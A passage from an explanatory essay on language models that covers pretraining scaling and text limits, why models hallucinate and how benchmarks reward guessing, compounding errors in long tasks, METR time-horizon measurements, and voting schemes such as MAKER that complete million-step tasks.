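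Chinchilla, also a base model, averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. It beat Gopher by more than 7 percentage points, although its loss on a sample of web pages was only 3.5% lower. (This difference in loss is still larger than the corrected formula predicts, perhaps because Hoffmann and colleagues also improved the training software.) A small difference in loss can therefore accompany a clear difference in performance on a test of knowledge.

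GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and described as its largest model so far, shows the gains from much more pretraining. Its post-training did not teach it to reason at length before answering. By OpenAI's own figures, it answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, compared with 38.2% for the earlier GPT-4o and 15% for o3-mini, a small model trained to reason. On problems from a 2024 high school mathematics competition, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7%, well above GPT-4o's 9.3% but far below o3-mini's 87.3%.

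This fits the idea that larger pretraining runs mostly help models learn things that the training text rarely mentions, such as obscure facts. Mathematics also improved, but a much smaller model with the right post-training improved far more. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI changed the post-training between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and hasn't published scores for the base models.

### The limited stock of text

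If text and model size should grow in equal proportion, a hundredfold increase in computation requires about ten times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters should train on 26.5 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters on 292 trillion. Researchers at Epoch estimated in 2024 that about 300 trillion tokens of public human text were usable, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. At the central estimate, the larger model would need nearly all of that text.

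This shortage could matter even though it would add little to average loss. According to the corrected formula, a model trained on 300 trillion tokens would lose only about 0.011 nats per token from having limited text, compared with 0.075 for Chinchilla. That is a long extrapolation, since none of the fitted runs used more than about 500 billion tokens. But even if the estimate is accurate, 0.011 nats per token is enough for the model to guess at random between "he" and "she" about once every 280 characters. The model would lack anything too rare to learn from 300 trillion tokens, and there would be no more human text of the same kind to learn it from.

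Developers can reuse text, as Hoffmann and colleagues did when they went through Wikipedia more than three times to train Chinchilla. Data quality also matters, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower when the data is better.

Synthetic text, which the K2-Horizon team used heavily, is the more ambitious remedy. If networks learn skills in order of frequency, synthetic text could make a rare skill common in the training data, which collecting more web pages can't do. A developer could generate a million worked examples of finding mistakes in derivations, and training on them would strongly favor learning that skill. The developer has to know which skills are missing and have a way to ensure that the examples are correct. Otherwise, errors made by the model that generates the examples will become more frequent in its successor's training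 data. When developers check the examples by running a program or verifying a proof, the check adds information that was never in the human text.

### Does pretraining still pay?

By November 2025, when Patel interviewed him again, Sutskever thought that scaling up the existing recipe was no longer enough. He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said that the field was returning to an age of research. Text for pretraining would run out, and he doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform what models could do. (His main reason concerned how badly models generalize compared with people, which is a separate argument.)

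Google had released Gemini 3 that same month. Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, credited its improvement to better pretraining and post-training, and said he saw no walls. He had direct knowledge of the training runs but an obvious interest in saying so. Google didn't publish the base models' scores.

They may both be right, since "better pretraining" can mean cleaner data or a more efficient network as well as a larger run. The scaling laws describe how loss changes when developers vary only the size of the network and the amounts of data and computation. They don't predict that loss would stop falling at the scales of 2025, or show that the next reduction would be worth the computation. The progress of deployed systems through 2026 can't settle the matter, because their developers also changed the post-training. A fair test would compare successive base models from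 one developer, on recent text and on tasks that need rare skills, and report how much computation each took. Few leading companies publish anything close to that.

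## Why do good predictors still state falsehoods?

Suppose a model is predicting the text of an obscure woman's obituary and has reached her birthday. If it has never seen the date, the prediction with the lowest expected loss gives each of the 365 days about the same probability. But when software samples from those probabilities, it states one date, which is wrong 364 times in 365. Lowering the temperature doesn't help, since no date is more likely to be right than any other.

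Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Plausible falsehoods like these are usually called hallucinations. The paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tries to explain why both training and testing encourage them.

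### Judging statements and making them

The paper's main theorem relates producing true statements to judging whether a given statement is true. Kalai and colleagues argue that producing them is harder, because a system that reliably produces only true statements has implicitly judged every alternative it could have produced.

To make this precise, they divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. They then imagine a test in which half the items come from the training text, which they assume contains no errors, and the other half are drawn evenly from E. Any language model can take this test. It labels a statement "valid" if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and "invalid" otherwise. For any base model:

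rate of false output ≥ 2 × (rate of mistakes on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output above the cutoff and the share of the training text above it.

The proof considers two kinds of mistake on the test. In the first, the model labels a false statement valid, which means it produces that statement with a probability above 1/|E|. The statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so each such mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's rate of false output as to its error rate on the test.

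In the second case, the model labels a true statement invalid. Suppose such statements make up 30% of the training text, and therefore 15% of the test. About 30% of a calibrated model's output will then also be statements below the cutoff. Few of these can be true, because there are only |V| true statements and each one below the cutoff has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of that 30% must therefore be false, which is again about twice the rate of mistakes on the test.

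Birthdays the model has never seen are the extreme case. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, so it labels every date invalid and gets half the test wrong. Each question has at most two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, so the lower bound on the error rate is 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or about 99.5%. The true error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

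The theorem applies to any method of fitting a probability distribution to text, regardless of the network's design or whether it predicts one token at a time. But it does depend on calibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes δ small, because if a model gave too much or too little total probability to statements above the cutoff, rescaling those probabilities would lower its loss. The assumption of error-free text is unrealistic, but they expect errors in the text to make a model's output worse.

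### Facts seen once

A model can memorize the birthdays in its training text, so its error rate on birthdays depends on how often new ones come up. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, that estimates this from the training text alone. If you remove one mention of a birthday at random, the chance that the remaining text never mentions that person's birthday is exactly the share of mentions that belong to people whose birthday is mentioned only once. The next birthday to come up should be new to the model with about the same probability.

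So if 20% of the birthday mentions in the training text are the only ones for their person, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues' full formula subtracts a few corrections:

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18%. With a million, it is only about 8%, because the third term is much larger. The bound is nearly the best possible, because a model that memorized every date it saw and guessed evenly for everyone else would be calibrated and would get about 20% wrong.

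The errors in the proof are all about people who never appeared in the training text. Facts seen only once are used to estimate how many such people there are, so the proof doesn't show that models forget those facts. The 20% figure assumes that people ask about birthdays as often as the training text mentions them. Someone who asks only about celebrities will see far fewer errors, and someone researching a family tree will see more.

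The central idea comes from a theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). The later paper extends this theorem to cover questions and the answer "I don't know". Kalai and Vempala use the example of a post about who had a tuna sandwich for lunch, where, and why. If half of such posts appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. More text may not help, because in many collections the share of items that appear only once stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

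Kalai and Vempala also note that their theorem doesn't explain errors in arithmetic or made-up references. Arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn, so there is no statistical reason to get it wrong. Published articles and court cases usually appear in many places, yet models have often made up fake ones. Some lawyers had to pay a $5,000 fine for submitting research that included such cases. These inventions must have some other cause, such as a network with too little room to store every title.

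The exact percentage is also less certain than the general relationship. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one version of the 2023 bound becomes vacuous once the training text is large enough, unless we make a further assumption about how probable the unseen facts are. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), an empirical study by Miao and Kearns, found that the effects of single mentions and miscalibration varied significantly with the model and the data. It seems best to treat the 20% as an illustration of a real pressure toward false statements, not as a forecast for a particular model.

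### Why a system can decline to answer

A model could avoid stating a falsehood by outputting "I don't know", but next-token training doesn't teach it when to do so. People write "I don't know her birthday" when they don't know it, but a base model is trained to produce that sentence as often as people would write it, which has little to do with what the model has learned about the birthday. Obituary writers almost always know the date, so a model imitating obituaries produces a date even if it hasn't learned the correct one.

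A model that output "I don't know" whenever it lacked the answer would do so far more often than the phrase appears in its training text. It would be a worse predictor, but it could avoid falsehoods entirely. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which is slightly too strong, since a base model that matched the true distribution of error-free text would make no errors either. They rule out such a model because matching that distribution would take a prohibitive amount of text.

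The theorem is therefore a problem for the trainability claim but not the ideal-predictor claim. It also explains why post-training has to change the model's objective, not just improve its predictions. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions show one sign of this change, as the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning but less closely afterwards. Kalai and Vempala interpret this as a tradeoff for fewer hallucinations, though a multiple-choice test measures a different kind of calibration from the one in their theorem.

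To decline to answer at the right times, a model needs some signal of whether its answer is reliable. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies that found such signals in models' internal activity and in their answers to questions about their own confidence. Inconsistent answers are another signal, since a model that gives three different birthdays in three attempts is probably guessing.

### The proof that hallucination is inevitable

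Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) show in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can learn every function a computer could calculate. They define hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a "ground truth" function of this kind, so any model used as a general problem solver will sometimes hallucinate.

Proofs of this kind typically use a diagonal argument, which starts with a list of all the models in some family and a series of questions. The argument then defines a function whose answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, whose answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on. A computer that can run the models can calculate this function, but every model on the list gets at least one of the function's answers wrong.

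The argument is valid, but we can infer very little from it about birthdays. It guarantees that each model will get some function wrong, but that function may be one nobody would ever ask about. Suzuki and colleagues make this objection in the title of *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), and in the subtitle they deny that "innate" inevitability can explain practical problems. A model could be wrong about infinitely many questions and still almost never be wrong in use, if people hardly ever ask those questions.

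The definition of hallucination also matters. Xu and colleagues count any disagreement with the ground truth, including "I don't know" when an answer exists. The database program above hallucinates constantly by this standard, although it never says anything false. Kalai and colleagues count declining to answer as valid, so Xu and colleagues' result doesn't refute theirs.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the theorem that models can't fully correct themselves and need outside help, such as retrieval systems or people. That may be good advice, but the theorem is a strange reason for it. A model combined with a fixed database is also a computer program, so the theorem applies to it too.

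### When the right answer is improbable

Models also make mistakes when the prompt contains everything they need. Asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time. Kalai and colleagues attribute this error to a poor model rather than missing information. The network receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason at length, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

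McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted a whole class of such mistakes from the way models are trained. ("Autoregression" here means next-token prediction.) They reasoned that a system trained to produce probable text would do worse when the right answer was improbable, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant. They also expected it to do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal difficulty. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, and these are some of GPT-4's results:

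| Task | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher that shifts letters 13 places | Ordinary sentence: 51% | Improbable words: 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Answer is an ordinary sentence: 97% | Answer is improbable: 53% |
| Decode other shift ciphers | Shift of 1: 82% | Shift of 2: 2% |
| Make a word from the letters of other words | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
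| Sort a list of words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse order: 32% |

The cipher results are especially hard to explain by difficulty. Anyone who can shift letters by one place and by three can shift them by two, but GPT-4 got 76% right with a shift of three and almost none right with a shift of two. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common online. Sorting provides a control. Alphabetical order appears in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order appear about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions.

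GPT-4's wrong answers were often fluent. One coded sentence should have read "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." This is sensible for a predictor that can only partly read the code. If the letters favor the right sentence by 10 to 1, but another sentence is 100 times as common in ordinary text, the common sentence is the better guess. Guessing this way becomes a fault when the user wants an exact decoding.

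GPT-4 had also gone through post-training, whose effects McCoy and colleagues left for later work. They assumed that prediction mattered more because it made up much more of the training. The pattern fits their theory well, but post-training examples probably also favor common tasks, so the experiments can't show that prediction caused the whole pattern.

A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. o1 did much better than GPT-4, especially on the rare tasks. When asked to form a word from the second letters of other words, it was right 99.9% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4. But its accuracy on the shift cipher still ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable.

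A model can score perfectly on a test and still have a weakness. On the original sorting test, o1 did about equally well in both directions, but a gap appeared when every word on the list began with "i". It also used far more tokens to make words from second letters than from first letters, though its accuracy was almost the same. So reasoning training greatly reduced the effect without removing it. These results are from 2024, so we can't use them to estimate how large the effect is in the much stronger reasoning models of 2026.

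### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer when it doesn't know. *I-CALM* (2026) describes some methods that reward declining during training and others that add a refusal rule to a finished model. Kalai and colleagues argue that most of the field's tests discourage developers from using these methods.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine were scored this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit for admitting ignorance, but possibly less than it gives for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

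They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Declining still scores zero. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is 90% sure can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 and has nothing to gain by answering. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and at t = 0 there is none, which is ordinary grading. (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but by its own formula it should be 3.)

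Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can reliably answer 60, and a guess on any of the other 40 has a 25% chance of being right. One model declines to answer those 40, and the other guesses.

| Grading | Model that declines | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 60 | 70 |
| Penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) | 60 | −200 |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that some school exams have used. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to mainstream tests and stating the confidence threshold for answering in the instructions, so that a single model can do well at every level of caution. They doubt that a few separate hallucination tests can outweigh the many that reward guessing. Search tools don't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still improves a model's score when its search finds nothing.

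This explanation is plausible, but it has less support than the theorem about pretraining. The paper examines how benchmarks are scored but doesn't compare models trained under different scoring rules. Developers also have commercial reasons to avoid false answers, whatever the benchmarks reward. And users who want a best guess may be annoyed by a model that keeps declining to answer, so models would probably still guess sometimes even if the benchmarks changed.

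### Do newer models err less or answer less?

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics that does penalize errors. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs it, gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. The −1 is the penalty for t = 0.5. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores zero. In November 2025 the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero.

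Scores have risen quickly since then. In an earlier 2026 ranking from Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy but came only third on the index. In a later ranking from Artificial Analysis, which includes Google's Gemini 4 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon the highest index. Since the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the other columns follow by arithmetic:

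| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | at most 68% | at most 14% | at least 18% | 54 |

The limits for Carbon follow from its index and the fact that no model got more than 68% right.

Newer models seem to make fewer errors both because they have more knowledge and because they decline to answer more often. Fable 5.1's rate of correct answers was 11 points higher than GPT-5.5's, and its rate of declining was 4 points higher, which suggests that most of its improvement came from greater knowledge. Carbon had no more knowledge than Fable 5.1 but came out ahead because it declined much more often. These models come from three different companies, so we can't tell from this comparison how any one developer's models changed.

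Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. This number is misleading by itself because a model can get a low rate by declining to answer, which doesn't require knowing much. In a ranking from around September 2026, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that declined nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly. GPT-5.5's rate was about 86% and Fable 5.1's about 69%. Even the model with the most knowledge gave a false answer more than twice as often as it declined.

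## Do small errors ruin long tasks?

Yann LeCun argues that small errors doom any system that writes one token at a time. Suppose each step has a probability e of taking the answer off course, independently of the other steps, and that the answer can never get back on course. The chance of completing n steps correctly is then:

(1 − e)^n

| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
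|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Researchers studying imitation learning made similar arguments more than a decade before LeCun. The arithmetic is correct, so the conclusion depends on whether the assumptions hold for language models.

The formula doesn't describe individual tokens well. Most positions in a text allow many acceptable continuations, so an unlikely token is often harmless. Reasoning models can write 10,000 tokens and then give a correct answer. Under the formula, they could do this at least half the time only if fewer than 1 token in 14,000 were a fatal mistake.

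### Mistakes that can be undone

Errors aren't independent, either. Suppose a model fails at 1% of its steps, but only because 1% of its tasks involve a subject it always gets wrong. It then completes 99% of its tasks, however long they are. But one error can also make others more likely, so dependence between errors can raise or lower the chance of completing a long task.

The assumption that every error is fatal matters more. A programmer who makes a typing mistake sees an error message and fixes it, and an AI agent that can run its code may do the same. If a model makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine in ten of those errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error. Its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. The model needs a way to detect its errors, and its repairs must not cause new ones.

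### A plan the network never learns

In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that errors can accumulate during generation but think this is the less serious problem. If a network has learned to predict each step well, software around it can check its output, back up and try again. They worry more that training might never produce an accurate predictor.

They demonstrate this with a simple puzzle. Several paths lead from a central starting point, and one of them ends at a goal. The network receives a shuffled list of the connections, along with the start and the goal, and must write out the path between them. Because only one connection leads into each point, the easy solution is to trace the path backward from the goal and then write it in reverse.

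In pretraining, however, a network always sees the correct earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Once it has seen the first point on the correct path, it can predict the second by following the only connection out of the first, and it can predict each later point the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. Only predicting the first point requires knowing where the path ends. Because the cheat predicts all the later points, they no longer help the network learn to trace the path, and the first point alone is too hard to learn from.

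When such a network has to write the whole path itself, it picks the first point at random and then follows that path without error. With five paths, it therefore succeeds about a fifth of the time, even on puzzles like those it trained on. Transformers, the usual design for language models, and Mamba, a different design, both failed this way. Training the network to predict several tokens of the answer at once, without showing it the earlier ones, solved the problem in some settings.

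Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no software wrapper could recover a plan from such a network. That is too strong for a puzzle with five paths, where a wrapper could reject wrong answers until the network guessed the right path. But the number of guesses needed grows with the number of options, so this method would be hopeless for a proof or a large program.

The networks learned only from documents that gave the answer with no working. People sometimes write down how they found an answer, and a model that wrote the backward path first would have an easy task at every token. So the experiment shows that next-token training can fail to teach planning. How often it fails on human text depends partly on how much of their working people write down.

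### A guarantee for longer passages

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves an apparently contrary result, that minimizing next-token loss can produce a network whose passages no checker of limited size and running time flags noticeably more often than real ones. A checker is a program that reads the beginning of a real document and the next k tokens, and looks for signs that a model wrote those k tokens, such as invalid steps in a derivation.

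The proof uses the checker to improve the model. Suppose a checker flags the model's passages more often than real ones, by a difference of α. Making the flagged continuations less probable would lower the average loss by at least α²/4k nats per token. So if a slightly larger network can't reduce the loss by that much, there is no such checker. Training doesn't require identifying which checkers are possible.

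This explains how learning to predict one token can produce coherence over many, but it relies on several assumptions:

- The network is recurrent, an older design that reads text in order and carries forward a working memory. Today's leading models mostly use transformers.
- Training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of that size. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this.
- The network may take as long as it needs. Its required size grows only polynomially with k, but the bound on its running time grows exponentially with k².

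The second assumption explains why the path puzzle doesn't contradict the theorem. A network that picks at random among five paths has a loss of about 2.3 bits at the first point, where a loss of zero is possible. It hasn't minimized its loss, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Training must also be extremely precise. To limit the checker's advantage to 10 percentage points over 100 tokens, it must leave no available improvement larger than 0.000025 nats per token. By comparison, Chinchilla's estimated loss was about 0.157 nats per token above the lowest achievable loss.

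Cao and Vempala say their theorem addresses accumulated error, because its guarantee doesn't weaken as documents get longer. But each test starts from a real document, not from the model's own earlier output. A model could pass every test of 100 tokens and still gradually go wrong over 10,000. And an extra 1% chance of error in each passage would add up over a long task, unless something corrected the errors.

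### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a nonprofit research organization, tests how long a task AI agents can complete. Its main measure is the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR estimates that it would succeed half the time at tasks that take skilled people two hours. The AI may finish much faster.

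The current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each AI agent then gets six independent runs at each task. METR fits a curve to the results:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)

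The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. They are zero at the 50% horizon, where the two chances are equal, and they fall by b each time task length doubles.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. They attribute the gains mainly to "greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes", along with better reasoning and tool use. If so, agents have become better at recovering from mistakes, which LeCun's formula leaves out. But the agents behind the recent gains had extensive post-training and used tools, so the trend can't show how far next-token training alone would have taken them.

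### A half-life for AI agents

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human work a task requires. This is LeCun's formula with human minutes in place of tokens. The 50% horizon then works like a radioactive half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

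If h is the 50% horizon, the horizon for a success rate p is:

h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.322 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. Ord found that this one-parameter model fitted METR's original data roughly as well as METR's own curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, compared with the 19 minutes Ord's model predicted.

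It did much worse on Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. That model's 50% horizon on METR's original suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, which gives a predicted 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes.

By February 2026, Ord had changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve in which the failure rate can change during a task. For every model, the best fit had a declining rate, so an agent that had got through the first hour would be less likely to fail in the second than in the first. The curve's shape parameter, which is 1 for a constant rate and lower for a declining one, was around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. A value of 0.6 still predicts an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes for Opus 4.5, and Ord says the discrepancy puzzles him.

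### Do agents get steadier, or are some tasks just easier?

Tasks of unequal difficulty could produce the same pattern even if an agent's failure rate stays constant during each task. Suppose an agent's half-life is 18 hours on 60% of tasks and 29 minutes on the rest, regardless of how long the tasks are. It will then succeed at about 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of tasks that take 4 hours 49 minutes, as Opus 4.5 does. The overall curve flattens because the agent fails at nearly all the long, hard tasks, so its remaining successes come from the easy ones.

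Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves can't rule it out. Whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, some mixture of tasks with constant failure rates gives exactly the same curve. For Opus 4.5, the ratio is less than a tenth.

Tasks that take people about the same time can differ a lot in difficulty for an AI agent. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent failed only because of occasional random slips, equally likely on every task of the same length, nearly all the tasks should have given mixed results. An agent evidently fails many long tasks because it can't do something they require, and retrying won't help with those.

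Repeated runs provide more information than a single success rate. If each task's failure rate stays constant throughout the task, a model should be as likely to succeed twice in a row at the same one-hour task as once at a two-hour task, provided that the longer tasks have the same mix of failure rates. Zhao tested this on METR's data and found no evidence that failure rates decline during a task. For the five strongest models in the older dataset, the results suggested that failure rates rise, as they would if errors compounded. In the newer dataset, the result depended on whether METR had measured or estimated how long the tasks take humans.

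This is a preprint by a single author, who says that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation. The results depend on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, such as that repeated runs are independent. A rising rate could also mean that difficulty increases faster than the time humans need. Researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths to tell these explanations apart.

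The 27-minute figure may also be fragile. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR's tasks get barely harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. If an agent's success rate is nearly flat across that range, a small change in the data can greatly change the task length at which it crosses 80%. So unequal difficulty probably explains part of Opus 4.5's gap, but nobody has shown that it explains all of it.

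At higher reliability, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. Ord's constant rate gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes. The mixture of easy and hard tasks gives about 1 minute, and METR's fitted curve, extended to 99%, gives about 7 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the results.

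### Horizons in 2026

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. If the failure rate were constant, the 80% horizon would be at least 5 hours 9 minutes. The measured one is still shorter, and the gap may be larger than these figures show because 16 hours is only a lower limit.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, because locating a model's horizon requires tasks that the model usually fails, and the suite has few of those left. The uncertainty was already wide for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). The human times are also uncertain, because METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer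 and relied on estimates for the others.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a work week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. But models did worse when success depended on judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

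Real work may also be less forgiving than METR's tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between the two, which says that very few of its tasks punish mistakes. An agent can recover from a failed test on a practice program in a few minutes, but it can't take back an email or restore a deleted database that had no backup. LeCun's assumption that errors are permanent is much closer to true for these actions. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the difference shows up in practice. He finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

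### When the model already has the plan

METR's tasks mix knowledge, planning and execution, so a failure could come from any of them. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated execution by giving models the knowledge and the plan. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. On every turn, it got one or more of these words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total.

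The title refers to a consequence of LeCun's formula. If each step succeeds with probability p, a model has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without an error. This is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Each of these two improvements would look negligible on a test of single steps, but lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long.

In the experiments, larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when both were almost perfect on a single turn. But accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, which the simple formula doesn't allow for. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer errors. Models, including the larger ones, made more mistakes when the record contained more wrong answers.

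That is what one would expect from a system that learned to continue documents, since a page full of arithmetic mistakes probably has a careless author. It also counts against the assumption that errors are independent, because one error makes the next more likely. But all these models had also gone through post-training, so the experiment can't show that learning to predict text is enough to cause the effect.

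Models trained to reason before answering were much less affected by errors from earlier turns. They could also execute far more steps in a single turn, with GPT-5 managing more than 1,000 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Early errors therefore don't have to lead to more errors, though the fix here involved more than next-token training.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) went much further, testing a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model working alone would need an error rate of about 1 in 1.5 million moves to have a 50% chance of finishing without a mistake.

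MAKER makes a new call to a language model for each move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The prompt leaves out the longer history, where earlier mistakes could accumulate. The system discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, since these are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. It counts each remaining answer as a vote and keeps requesting answers until one has three more votes than any other.

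With GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap model, the system made every move correctly. To see why voting helps so much, suppose that 1 answer in 500 is wrong, that errors are independent, and, as the worst case, that all wrong answers to a given step agree. These are the chances of completing the whole puzzle:

| Required lead | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
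| 1 vote (no real voting) | 1 in 500 | Practically 0 |
| 2 votes | 1 in 249,000 | 1.5% |
| 3 votes | 1 in 124 million | 99% |

Each vote added to the required lead divides the error rate by about 500, so the lead only needs to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. Voting fails if the model consistently makes the same mistake.

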